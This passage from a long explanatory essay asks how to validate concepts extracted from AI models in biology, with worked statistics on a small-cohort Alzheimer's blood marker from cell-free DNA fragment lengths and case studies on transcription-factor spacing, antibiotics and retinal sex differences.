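The main measure could have hidden a benefit, because moving a diagnosis from stage 4 to stage 3 may help the patient a lot but doesn't change the combined count of stage 3 and 4 cancers. There are some signs of such a benefit. Stage 4 diagnoses were 14% lower in the tested group, although the interval (0.74 to 1.00) just includes no effect. The trial's own account, from NHS-Galleri, reports that for the 12 cancer types the reduction grew from 9% in the first round to 26% in the third, and that the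 tested group had more stage 3 cancers.

But testing also led to more diagnoses overall. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reports 3,637 cancers in the tested group and 3,400 in the other. Nobody knows how many of the extra 237 would ever have caused harm. The trial has not yet shown whether testing prevents deaths, which is the question studied in phase 5. While the trial was still running, *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* called its use of cancer stage as the main outcome unprecedented and questioned how to interpret three years of follow-up.

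*Grail multicancer early detection test* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) quotes a *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial that answers the question of population-wide screening with "an unambiguous 'no.'" McGill University's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* describes a split among advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration. The Cancer Letter's *Letai* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the test was nevertheless heading for approval, while the director of the National Cancer Institute held that the data did not support widespread use.

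Galleri therefore has good evidence of clinical validity but little evidence of clinical utility. If Grail had claimed only that many tumours leave a recognisable methylation pattern in the blood, the trial would have strongly confirmed it. Claims about extracted concepts are usually claims that a pattern exists, so they need a different final test from a screening programme.

### A staged test for extracted concepts

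The table adapts the omics standards to extracted concepts. The stages run roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and the early ones need only a computer.

| Stage | Omics counterpart | What counts as passing | Usual shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool check | Analytical validity | The feature reappears with new seeds, and the same analysis finds nothing as good in random networks or partly random SAEs | Showing the inputs that activate the feature most |
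| 2. Use by the model | None | Changing the feature changes the output as predicted in advance, and by more than changing similar random features does | Reporting a probe's accuracy |
| 3. Locked restatement | The Institute of Medicine's locked test | A written rule, with cut-offs, that other people can measure without the model and that closely follows the feature | Leaving the description vague enough to fit any result |
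| 4. Baselines | The checklist's search for artifacts, and comparison with existing markers | The rule adds a preset amount to a prediction from confounders and known facts, and beats random features | Comparing the rule only with guessing |
| 5. New site | Phase 3 and PRoBE | The unchanged rule reaches a preset minimum on new samples that the team measures blind | Using a random split, or adjusting the cut-off at the new site |
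| 6. Laboratory intervention | Phase 5, which also intervenes instead of observing | Changing the thing itself in cells, tissue or animals changes the outcome, and a control intervention does not | Changing the feature in the model, or citing a plausible mechanism |
| 7. Independent replication | Other laboratories' own versions of a test, as with p-tau217 | A separate team gets the same result from the written rule and fresh samples | Citing a second paper that used the same public data |

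Stage 3 requires more than the omics standards do. A biomarker team can lock a 70-gene formula without saying what it means. An interpretability team could likewise freeze its model and SAE and call the feature's activation a locked test, but that would fix a measurement without defining the concept. The team has to turn "disordered collagen" into something like "at the edge of the tumour, more than 30% of collagen fibres lie at over 45 degrees to their neighbours", which a laboratory with a microscope could check on patients the model has never seen.

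Writing the rule down also tests whether the feature is named correctly. If the fibre measurement barely correlates with the feature's activation, the feature is about something else, however well it predicts relapse. If the two correlate well but the feature predicts relapse with an AUROC of 0.75 and the fibre rule with only 0.65, the feature may capture something about collagen that the rule leaves out, or it may partly reflect which hospital the data came from. The team can't claim the 0.10 difference as knowledge about collagen until it finds out which.

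At stage 4 the team needs to report how much the rule adds to the other predictors. For example, the hospital and scanner alone might predict relapse with an AUROC of 0.60. Adding age, tumour grade and a measure of proliferation might raise this to 0.74, and adding the fibre rule might raise it to 0.78. Only the last increase, of 0.04, would be evidence for the concept. A European study called TRANSBIG tested the 70-gene breast cancer signature in a similar way, alongside clinical facts that doctors already had, and found that it added relatively little.

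The team should also decide beforehand the smallest gain it will accept, and apply PRoBE's rule that the whole confidence interval must lie above that minimum. If the minimum is 0.02 and the estimated gain is 0.04 with an interval of 0.01 to 0.07, the result doesn't pass yet, because the true gain could still be too small to matter. Data from more patients could show whether the gain is above or below the minimum.

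Several validation stages filter out false concepts better than one. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidate concepts are real, and that each stage passes 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. After one stage, 9 real concepts and 99 false ones remain. After two, about 8 real and 10 false remain, and after three, about 7 real and 1 false.

This works only if the stages catch different faults. The purple stain feature would pass the first three, since it is stable, the model uses it, and anyone can measure a slide's colour. More checks on the model would not catch the fault. The feature fails at stage 4 if someone has recorded which hospital each slide came from, and at stage 5 otherwise. The laughter signature fails only at stage 4, where the team compares it with random genes. An "ATP-binding" feature that really marks a protein family might pass every stage before stage 6, when a chemist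 destroys the binding site and the feature stays active.

### Where the comparison with biomarkers breaks down

Blood samples are limited. Pepe and colleagues describe the stored samples for rare cancers as particularly precious, and want researchers to agree on how good a marker must be before using any to test it. A model can be reused without limit, so researchers can run the same slide through it a million times and alter a different feature each time, which is why stage 2 has no counterpart in patients. They can also give the model inputs that no patient could supply, such as one tumour in two different stains.

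The same freedom makes it easy for a team to fool itself. It can try thousands of features, several layers and many wordings of a description until one predicts relapse, and its paper may mention only that last attempt. Biomarker researchers had this problem too, but each attempt on new blood cost them money. Interpretability teams therefore have a greater need to lock their rule before testing it and to record how many candidates they tried. Their test data are just as limited, and if they revise the fibre rule after seeing a new hospital's results, that hospital can no longer provide an independent test.

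A scientific concept also doesn't need clinical utility, so it doesn't require screening trials or death counts. If disordered collagen does promote relapse, that is worth knowing even if it never changes a treatment. But a concept that researchers present as a mechanism has to pass stage 6, which a biomarker such as MammaPrint can skip. The equivalent of the context of use is the scope of the claim. A team should state in which tissues, species and kinds of data it expects the concept to hold, since otherwise it can blame any failure on the wrong setting.

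Some researchers will object that requiring all seven stages would slow exploration too much, since an SAE can find a feature in seconds but a laboratory experiment can take a year. If journals demanded every stage, small groups could publish almost nothing, and real concepts with weak early evidence would go unreported. The omics standards reflect similar concerns. Pepe and colleagues offered the phases as guidance, noted that some markers could skip one, and called the process "not necessarily linear". McShane and colleagues accept that early studies may be unable to meet every criterion, and Kim and colleagues consider rough measurements acceptable for generating hypotheses.

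Each stage supports a stronger claim than the last, and a team can publish after any of them if it claims no more than that stage supports. After stage 1, it can say that the model contains a feature that responds to disordered collagen, and after stage 2, that the model relies on that feature. Stages 3 to 5 support the claim that disordered collagen predicts relapse beyond what doctors already know. Only stage 6 supports the claim that disordered collagen contributes to relapse. A group without a laboratory could still usefully take a concept as far as stage 4 and publish the locked rule for others to test.

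Even so, early studies need care. PRoBE's designers later recommended properly collected samples for discovery studies too, because false discoveries had been a persistent problem in the field. Vidal and colleagues report the workshop's view that skipping steps is "counterproductive", especially when a marker lacks a strong biological foundation. A concept new to science will usually lack one. The quickest checks in the table take little time compared with a laboratory experiment, so even an exploratory paper has little reason to omit them.

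## How strong is the evidence for the Alzheimer's marker read out of a DNA model?

In January 2026, Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models of brain disease, announced a new kind of blood marker for Alzheimer's. They found it by examining a model that Prima Mente had trained on human DNA. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that the model detected Alzheimer's mainly from the lengths of the DNA fragments in a blood sample, and that a simple rule based on those lengths also worked on a second group of people. Goodfire's *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, a page for prospective customers, calls this "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

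This claim is easier to check than most claims about extracted concepts, because Goodfire published its sample sizes, confidence intervals and a list of limitations, and other laboratories have measured the lengths of DNA fragments in blood for years.

### Why DNA fragments have preferred lengths

When cells die, enzymes cut up their DNA, and some of the pieces, called cell-free DNA, reach the blood. The review *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives their half-life as 15 to 30 minutes, so a blood sample shows which cells have died recently. Most of the DNA comes from white blood cells, but a diseased organ can add its own.

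Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes. About 147 base pairs (the paired letters of DNA) wrap around the core of each spool, and another protein holds about 20 more in place, as *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains. Enzymes cut most easily between the spools, so the most common fragments in blood are about 167 base pairs long. Fragments also keep their original cell's methylation pattern, which differs between cell types and so gives a clue to which cells are dying.

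Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, learned from both DNA letters and methylation, with each token representing either one letter or a methyl group. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* describes three versions, the largest with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.9 trillion tokens. The model learned first to predict the next token and then to reconstruct sequences, and neither task involved a diagnosis.

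To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente trained a separate classifier on the activations of Pleiades. It used blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had the disease, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex. The classifier works in four steps:

1. It keeps only the fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between cell types relevant to Alzheimer's.
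2. Pleiades turns each fragment into a list of activations.
3. The classifier combines the fragments from each region into one summary of that region.
4. It combines the regions into one summary of the person, and predicts from that whether the person has Alzheimer's.

The 81 samples contained over 30 billion fragments, or about 370 million per person. That is plenty for measuring each person's DNA precisely, but the classifier had only 81 people from which to learn the difference between patients and controls.

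### From nine features to eleven measurements

Goodfire began with probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes recovered a fragment's length and methylation accurately, and its place in the genome less accurately. Recovering length is weak evidence that Pleiades learned anything, because a longer fragment has more tokens.

To find out what the disease classifier uses, Goodfire trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This would be less surprising if most of the SAE's features track length, because nine chosen at random would then mostly correlate with it too.

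Goodfire then reduced each fragment's activations to three numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The fragments fell along a U-shaped curve in order of length. Goodfire measured how sharply the curve bends at each length and found that several lengths stood out, including some near 147 and 167 base pairs. Goodfire interpreted this as a sign that the model devotes extra capacity to lengths that matter in biology.

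The map adds little to the case for a marker. Principal component analysis often bends a smoothly varying quantity into a horseshoe, so the U shape needs no biological explanation. Goodfire also describes the curvature near 167 inconsistently, as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another. If both minima and peaks count as special, more lengths will look special by chance. And 167 is the most common fragment length in plasma, so a model trained on these fragments would probably represent it distinctively whether or not its abundance changes in Alzheimer's.

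Goodfire then wrote a rule that doesn't need Pleiades. It calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions, for a total of 2,478 candidate features. The measures included the median and the share of fragments too short to wrap around a nucleosome core. Goodfire then drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people, selected features in each, and kept the 11 features selected in at least 90 resamples. It combined these in a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability.

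The rule is the best part of the study because any team that can sequence a blood sample can test it. To support calling the rule a distillation of the model, Goodfire would have to compare the rule's scores with the model's person by person, because two classifiers can have the same AUROC and misclassify different people.

The resampling protects less against luck than it appears to, because every resample comes from the same 81 people. A feature that happens to differ between these patients and these controls will also differ in most resamples. If all 2,478 candidates were noise, and the only requirement for selection in each resample were the usual one-in-twenty threshold, about three would still be selected in 90% of the resamples. The real number could be higher or lower, since Goodfire's selection method may have been stricter and measures from the same region overlap. Only a test on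 other people can show whether the 11 features work.

### What 25 people can show

That test used 25 people from OPTIMA, the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing. They differed from the training group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them, and possibly in how their blood was collected and its DNA sequenced. For comparison, Goodfire built rules the same way from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the DNA came from, the two kinds of measurement earlier Alzheimer's studies had used.

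| Features in the rule | AUROC in OPTIMA | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The intervals are wide because the AUROC is the fraction of patient-control pairs in which the patient scores higher, and 25 people make few independent pairs. If there were 12 patients and 13 controls, they would form 156 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the patient scored higher in about 122 of them. Each patient would appear in 13 pairs, so if one patient's score fell from the highest to the lowest, the AUROC would drop by 0.08.

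A formula that James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published in 1982 estimates the standard error, the typical distance between a measured AUROC and the true one:

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*m* × *n*)

Here *A* is the AUROC, *m* is the number of patients and *n* is the number of controls. *Q*₁ is the chance that two random patients both score higher than one random control, and the formula approximates it as *A*/(2 − *A*). *Q*₂ is the chance that one random patient scores higher than two random controls, approximated as 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). For an AUROC of 0.78, *Q*₁ is 0.639, *Q*₂ is 0.684 and *A*² is 0.608, so

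SE² = (0.172 + 11 × 0.031 + 12 × 0.075) / 156 ≈ 0.0091

and the standard error is about 0.095. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or 0.186, which gives 0.59 to 0.97. Goodfire's own interval is very similar.

The result is probably not pure chance. With these numbers, a useless rule would score 0.78 or more just under 1% of the time. Goodfire tried three kinds of feature and three combinations on the same people, which gives luck a few more opportunities, but not many. The trouble is that the interval covers everything from a nearly worthless test to an excellent one. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so reducing it from 0.186 to 0.05 would take nearly 14 times as many, or about 350. (Applying the full formula to larger groups gives a slightly lower figure, about 330.)

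Goodfire also states that fragment length generalizes better than the older kinds of measurement. The estimates differ by 0.23, but the interval for methylation reaches 0.79. The standard error for methylation is about 0.117, and if the errors of the two rules are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.095² + 0.117²) ≈ 0.151

If the two rules' errors are uncorrelated, the 95% interval for the difference between them runs from −0.07 to 0.53, which includes zero. But both rules scored the same 25 people, so their errors may be correlated, and a correlation above about 0.4 would narrow the interval enough to exclude zero. Goodfire could settle this by resampling the 25 people and recalculating the difference each time, but it does not report doing so. If the true difference is 0.23, a test on about 80 people would have an 80% chance of detecting it.

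The case for combining the features is weaker still. Goodfire says methylation and cell type add to the signal from length, but the improvement from 0.78 to 0.84 amounts to about nine of the 156 pairs. A change that small could easily be chance, even if the two rules' errors were highly correlated.

Goodfire also tried a classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.62. Judging by the width of that interval, the test probably included over 100 people. Goodfire suggests that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's and so could help doctors tell the two diseases apart. The result is evidence against the classifier detecting a general sign of brain disease, but it doesn't rule out an artifact. A classifier that had learned a difference in how the Oxford team handled blood from patients and controls would also fail on Parkinson's, provided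 that the Parkinson's team handled both groups' blood the same way.

### What else changes fragment length

After a blood draw, white blood cells burst in the tube and release DNA in much longer pieces than the fragments already in the plasma (the liquid part of blood). The longer a laboratory takes to separate the cells from the plasma, the more of this DNA leaks into it. *Effects of Collection and Processing Procedures on Plasma Circulating Cell-Free DNA* followed 231 samples from cancer patients, some for a week. The amount of DNA rose steadily in ordinary tubes, which contain the anticoagulant EDTA, but stayed stable in tubes with a preservative. *Pre-analytical optimization of cell-free DNA and extracellular vesicle-derived DNA for mutation detection* found a significant rise after a 24-hour delay, and *Emerging frontiers of cell-free DNA fragmentomics* cites evidence of contamination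 after more than six hours in EDTA tubes.

Most of these studies measured the amount of DNA, not its length. *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* measured both, by counting how many short and long stretches of selected genes survived intact. Fragment size differed significantly between seven commercial DNA extraction kits. In 219 clinical samples, fragments were shorter in plasma from immediately processed blood than in archived plasma.

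Tube type seems to matter less if laboratories follow the instructions. The same study took blood from 23 healthy volunteers and found no significant difference in fragment size between EDTA tubes processed within an hour and preservative tubes processed after 24 or 72 hours. *Combining variant detection and fragment length analysis improves detection* drew blood from nine lung cancer patients into both types of tube and found no effect on a score based on fragment length. But *Evaluation of automatic cell free DNA extraction metrics* tabulates 27 studies of such effects and calls their recommendations "somewhat contradictory", because few of the studies used the same methods.

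Fragment length also depends on the person. Liu and colleagues describe a study of healthy people in which the share of short fragments rose significantly 30 minutes after a meal and the share of longer ones fell. After two hours, the study found the opposite trend. The overall distribution of lengths changes little with age, but detailed comparisons of young people, older people and centenarians found less DNA from certain parts of the genome in the elderly, including the places where genes start and end. Each of Goodfire's 11 features describes one region, so changes confined to particular regions are the most likely to affect them.

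Goodfire sensibly guarded against such effects by ranking each person's regions by average fragment length instead of using the raw lengths. If three regions have average lengths of 160, 165 and 170 base pairs, they get ranks 1, 2 and 3. A kit that makes every fragment look five base pairs longer leaves those ranks unchanged. But if contamination adds 12 base pairs to the first region only, the lengths become 172, 165 and 170, and the ranks become 3, 1 and 2. Contamination could affect regions unevenly like this if some have fewer genuine fragments to dilute the white-cell DNA.

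A study of other Alzheimer's patients shows that the concern is realistic. In *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease*, Macías, Alba-Linares and colleagues (2025) compared methylation in the cell-free DNA of 35 patients and 35 healthy controls. They traced the largest source of variation in their data to long DNA that did not belong in the samples. It made up 55% of the total DNA in patients and 42% in controls, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Samples with more of the long DNA also had higher methylation readings, so the team adjusted for the amount of long DNA. After this adjustment and a correction for the number of tests, no single methylation site differed significantly between patients and controls, which fits Goodfire's poor results with methylation.

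Goodfire associates Alzheimer's with unusually short DNA fragments, so extra long DNA in patients' samples would tend to hide that signal. But at another hospital, the volunteers' samples could have the extra long DNA instead, for example if a clinic processes patients' blood immediately while volunteers' blood waits for a courier.

The OPTIMA test gives some protection against confounders, because a confounder could produce the result only if it distinguished patients from controls in the same direction in both cohorts. A faulty batch of chemicals in the first study is unlikely to do that. Differences that accompany the disease, such as medication, weight loss or the time since the last meal, could. So could age, if the OPTIMA patients were older than the OPTIMA controls. Both cohorts were also recruited in Oxford, so they may share local practices for collecting blood.

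A laboratory could test within weeks whether sample handling, the main suspected confounder, affects the 11-feature score. It could draw two tubes of blood from each volunteer, process one immediately and the other a day later, and compare the scores. If anyone recorded the processing delays, storage times and extraction kits for the original samples, researchers could also check whether these alone predict who has Alzheimer's.

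### What the model added

Doctors were interested in fragment length long before Pleiades. Liu and colleagues trace the study of fragment patterns to a 2012 patent based on the finding that cancer patients have shorter fragments. Later researchers developed this finding into tests for several cancers. Researchers had also studied fragment length in brain disease. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2020) compared 48 people who had just had a stroke with 20 healthy people.

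Researchers had also studied DNA fragment lengths in Alzheimer's before Goodfire's announcement. The same review by Liu and colleagues, published four months earlier, cites an exploratory study in which patients had significantly less DNA at the 166-base-pair peak than healthy older people, and less at a second peak near 500. But Macías and colleagues found almost identical median lengths in patients and controls, 167 and 165 base pairs. The two results are compatible, because the height of a peak can change while the median stays the same. Goodfire acknowledges the work on cancer and says that nobody had systematically applied fragment patterns to Alzheimer's. That may be true, but it is a smaller claim than discovering a new class of marker. The new part is the pattern of lengths across particular regions.

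Goodfire's main defence is that interpretability served as "hypothesis triage", deciding which of many possible signals to test first. Its researchers had expected methylation to dominate because recent Alzheimer's studies had focused on it. Examining Pleiades led them to fragment length instead. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's Dan Balsam called the work "maybe the first example" of learning something new from a model and turning it into a testable hypothesis.

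This is a reasonable use of interpretability, and it doesn't require the model to be right about the biology. But in this case there were few candidates to sort through. Length, methylation and cell type are familiar ways to analyse cell-free DNA, and Goodfire built a rule from each with the same procedure. A team without Pleiades could have built the same three rules and found that length did best. The harder selection, from 2,478 measurements to 11, came from ordinary statistics on the 81 people. The thresholds for what counts as a short fragment did come from the map, but Goodfire notes that they agree with the known size of a nucleosome, so a team could probably have found similar ones in a textbook.

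A single success also can't show that triage works. Researchers would need to test many suggestions from models and many from experts working on the same data, then compare how often each kind holds up in new patients. If the models' suggestions hold up more often, triage saves laboratory time even if most of them fail.

There is also no sign yet that Pleiades detects Alzheimer's better than the simple rules do. *BioByte 146*, from the newsletter Decoding Bio, puts the full model's AUROC at about 0.82, roughly the same as the combined rule's. The trade publication GEN reports an 89% success rate in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, rising to 97% with protein markers such as p-tau217. Because p-tau217 performs very well alone, we can't tell how much Pleiades adds to the 97% without the proteins' own score on the same people.

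### A pilot study

The research post is much more cautious than the page for customers. It calls the work an early proof of concept, notes that the sample is small and comes from a narrow population, and attributes the wide intervals to limited statistical power. It also says fragment length may be predictive "because it correlates with confounders", and that establishing a mechanism will take experiments. The page for customers says the rule outperformed earlier kinds of marker on an independent cohort, but doesn't mention that the cohort had 25 people. The description "first major finding" is hard to reconcile with the limitations Goodfire reported.

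No result from a larger cohort appears to have come out by early December 2026, although Goodfire said in January that validation in larger cohorts was under way. In *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, Goodfire also promised experimental validation and a publication. In the March interview, Balsam described the work as a pilot study that needed more cohorts, and said the companies were considering laboratory experiments. A later paper on the model, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, mentions cell-free DNA in its abstract but not Alzheimer's, though this may only reflect the interests of the machine-learning conference that accepted it. There has been little outside comment. Decoding Bio's was favourable, but it summarised the results without examining the sample size or possible confounders.

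A larger test may already be possible. GEN reports that Prima Mente is using Pleiades in SANDBOX, a clinical study at 15 UK sites. If the study includes about 350 people with confirmed diagnoses, the companies could apply the 11-feature rule unchanged and estimate its AUROC to within about 0.05. They could also check whether the rule works at each site and whether it adds anything to the protein tests that doctors can already order. The Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Blood Test Could Bring Highly Accurate Diagnosis into Everyday Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study in which both specialists and primary care doctors diagnosed patients with around 90% accuracy after seeing the results of such a test.

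On the five-phase scale for biomarkers, the fragment-length rule has been tested in an exploratory study and in a first, small attempt at phase 2, which used people who already had a diagnosis. Prima Mente presents Pleiades as a tool for early detection. Supporting that claim would require a phase 3 study of blood that people gave years before their symptoms began.

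## Which extracted concepts have survived an experiment?

Researchers have tested a few older extracted concepts in laboratory experiments, but not yet the fragment-length rule for Alzheimer's. The best-known tested concepts involve proteins that bind DNA, compounds that kill bacteria, and photographs of the eye. They date from 2021 to 2024, before SAEs became common in biology.

### How Nanog binds DNA

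Transcription factors attach to DNA at short sequences called motifs. Biologists had identified many motifs by 2020, but it was unclear how much the distance between two motifs affects binding. *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (Avsec, Weilert and colleagues, 2021) studied this with a network called BPNet, which takes 1,000 letters of mouse DNA and predicts where four factors (Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4) bind in embryonic stem cells. The training measurements were precise to a single letter, so the network could learn the exact shape of the footprint each factor leaves. On chromosomes kept out of training, BPNet predicted the positions of strong binding about as well as a repeat of the experiment did. It was much worse at predicting the total binding in a region. Those predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with the measurements, compared with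 0.94 between repeat experiments.

To find out what BPNet had learned about distance, the team ran experiments on the network:

1. They put a Nanog motif into random DNA and recorded the height of the predicted Nanog footprint, *h*₁.
2. They added another motif *d* letters away and recorded the new height, *h*₂.
3. They calculated *h*₂/*h*₁, which measures how much the added motif helps Nanog to bind, and repeated this for many values of *d*.

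When the added motif was for Nanog or Sox2, the ratio rose and fell periodically as *d* increased. Attribution scores around Nanog motifs showed the same pattern, with a period of 10.5 ± 0.3 letters. The DNA helix makes one full turn every 10 to 11 letters, so motifs separated by a multiple of that distance are on the same side of the molecule.

Five networks trained on different parts of the data gave the same pattern, which also appeared in the distances between Nanog motifs in the mouse genome and in the raw binding measurements. Counting common distances would have been misleading, because 83% of the most frequent ones came from the remains of ancient viruses that had copied themselves around the genome, carrying several motifs at fixed distances. Avsec and colleagues could separate these distances from the rest because attribution highlighted the few letters that affected binding, while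 a count of letters highlighted the whole viral sequence.

They then tested the network's predictions in living cells. They chose one region with a Sox2 motif and a Nanog motif about 120 letters apart, and used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change two letters in one motif or the other. For each edit, they grew three separate cell lines and measured binding again. Breaking the Sox2 motif removed Sox2's footprint, nearly eliminated Nanog binding close by, and weakened Nanog binding at the Nanog motif. Breaking the Nanog motif removed Nanog's footprint and reduced the waves of Nanog binding around it, but had no noticeable effect on Sox2 binding. BPNet had predicted all of these results, including that Sox2 helps Nanog bind but not the reverse.

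Neither edit changed the distance between the motifs, so the experiment did not directly test the 10.5-letter rule, though it is often cited as confirming it. Such a test would insert five letters between the motifs, putting them on opposite sides of the helix, and separately insert ten or eleven, bringing them back into line. If the rule is right, Nanog binding should fall with the short insertion and largely recover with the longer one. The claim that help between the motifs runs only one way has better support, although two edits in one region are little evidence for a rule about the whole genome.

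Later work supports the spacing rule but doesn't settle it. *MEPP* (2022) introduced a statistical method that looks for correlations between binding and the positions of nearby motifs, and found that Sox2 motifs around bound Nanog motifs also follow a period of about 10 letters. It used coarser binding data and no BPNet model, so BPNet probably didn't create the pattern. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* (2025) varied the distance experimentally, but for a different pair of factors. BPNet predicted that a nearby motif for the factor TFAP2C would increase the binding of another factor, TEAD4, more than 2.5-fold, and that a TEAD4 motif would increase TFAP2C binding much less. The researchers moved the TEAD4 motif to a new position in three stretches of regulatory DNA and measured their activity with luciferase, an enzyme that makes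 cells glow. They concluded that TFAP2C's effect on TEAD4 depends on the distance between their motifs. This makes BPNet's predictions about distance more credible in general, but the spacing rule for Nanog still has to be tested in its own experiment.

Nanog's motif also seems to matter for binding but not for how open the DNA is. In *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs* (2025), a model of binding found the motif, but a model trained to predict openness did not. Nobody knows why the spacing matters, but Avsec and colleagues suggest that Nanog may touch neighbouring proteins on the same side of the helix or bind DNA wound around a nucleosome, where only one side is exposed.

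### A class of antibiotics

A team led from MIT extracted a concept from networks that predict which compounds kill bacteria (Wong, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*). The team first tested 39,312 compounds on *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and blood infections, and found that 512 strongly inhibited its growth. They also measured whether the compounds harmed human cells, trained networks on both sets of results, and used the networks to score 12,076,365 other compounds.

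To find which part of a high-scoring molecule mattered, the team had a search algorithm remove atoms and bonds while the network scored what was left. The smallest piece that still scored well was the "rationale" for the prediction. Several promising molecules that shared a rationale might belong to a new structural class, a family of compounds built around the same core. A new class is valuable because bacteria that resist existing antibiotics may have no defence against it, and because chemists can vary the core to make better drugs.

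The team tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that active ones were more common in the classes suggested by the rationales. One class worked against methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and bacteria did not easily become resistant to it. In mice, treatment reduced the number of MRSA bacteria about tenfold in both skin and deep thigh infections. The compounds appear to work by disrupting the electrical and chemical gradient that bacteria maintain across their membranes.

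These experiments are stronger evidence that the compounds work than that the network identified the right atoms. A molecule containing the predicted core could kill bacteria because of some other part. The higher success rate among compounds with a rationale is evidence against this, but the most direct test is to make close variants of an active compound, changing the core in some and only the rest in others, and see which ones stop working.

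The class is also a long way from yielding a medicine. Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026), in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, write that about 90% of drug candidates fail in preclinical studies or the first phase of human trials because of toxicity or lack of efficacy. Such a failure would not necessarily refute the extracted concept, which is that compounds with a certain core kill certain bacteria. A compound can do that and still be toxic to the liver.

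### Men's and women's retinas

In 2018, researchers at Google reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina with an AUROC of 0.97. This surprised eye doctors, who knew of no visible difference between the sexes and could do no better than guess. Predicting sex from the retina is therefore an unusually clean test for concept extraction. The patient's sex is on record, so the right answer is certain, but experts have no list of known features to compare their findings with.

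Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained their own network on this task and studied maps of the regions that influenced its answers. From these they wrote down 14 hypotheses about how men's and women's retinas differ, each of which they could measure without the network. They tested all 14 on a separate set of photographs, and nine showed significant differences. They then tested those nine on another new set, and five held up:

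- Men's retinal blood vessels had a greater total length.
- They had more branches.
- They had more nodes, the points where vessels meet or divide.
- Vessels covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina.
- The area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was darker.

If all nine hypotheses had been false, a test with a one-in-twenty threshold would have passed fewer than one of them on average, so the differences are very unlikely to be luck. They do not amount to five separate discoveries, however. A network of vessels with more branches usually has more nodes and a greater total length, so the first three results may reflect a single difference.

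The differences could also be real in the photographs without reflecting much difference in the vessels. Men's eyes are slightly longer on average than women's. A camera with a fixed angle of view captures a little more of the retina in a longer eye, and therefore more vessel. Researchers could check this by comparing men and women whose eyes are equally long. Eye size would probably not explain the darker area around the optic disc.

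The team also taught the new features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists were no better than chance, or than 31 people with no expertise, at telling men's retinas from women's. Afterwards they did significantly better. They had no access to the network's activations, so their improvement confirms that the written descriptions carry real information. The claim was only that men's and women's retinas differ, and new photographs are the right test for that. There was no laboratory intervention, and it is hard to imagine what one would be.

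### The phage feature in Evo 2

More recent work has produced atlases, catalogues of thousands of SAE features from one model. The best-known DNA atlas comes from Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues; preprint February 2025, *Nature* March 2026) describes features that are active on genes, introns (the stretches that cells cut out of the RNA copy of a gene), the boundaries between introns and the rest of the gene, and motifs that resemble those of known human transcription factors. One feature becomes active after mutations that disrupt a gene's reading frame. Several features marked the parts of genes in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data.

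The team found most of these using what they call contrastive feature search. They chose a biological concept, collected DNA that contains it, and looked for features that were more active there than elsewhere. Like a probe, this search can't find a concept that biologists lack, because they would not know which DNA to collect. The team also concentrated on layer 26 because, according to Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, its features looked the most biologically interesting on a first inspection. Unfamiliar concepts in other layers would have been easy to miss.

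The most intriguing feature, number 19,746, is the "prophage" feature described earlier. Besides viral DNA in bacterial genomes, it is active inside CRISPR arrays, the natural immune records from which the gene-editing tool takes its name. When a bacterium survives an attack by a phage (a virus that infects bacteria), it can store a snippet of the phage's DNA, called a spacer, between copies of a short repeated sequence:

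repeat – spacer – repeat – spacer – repeat

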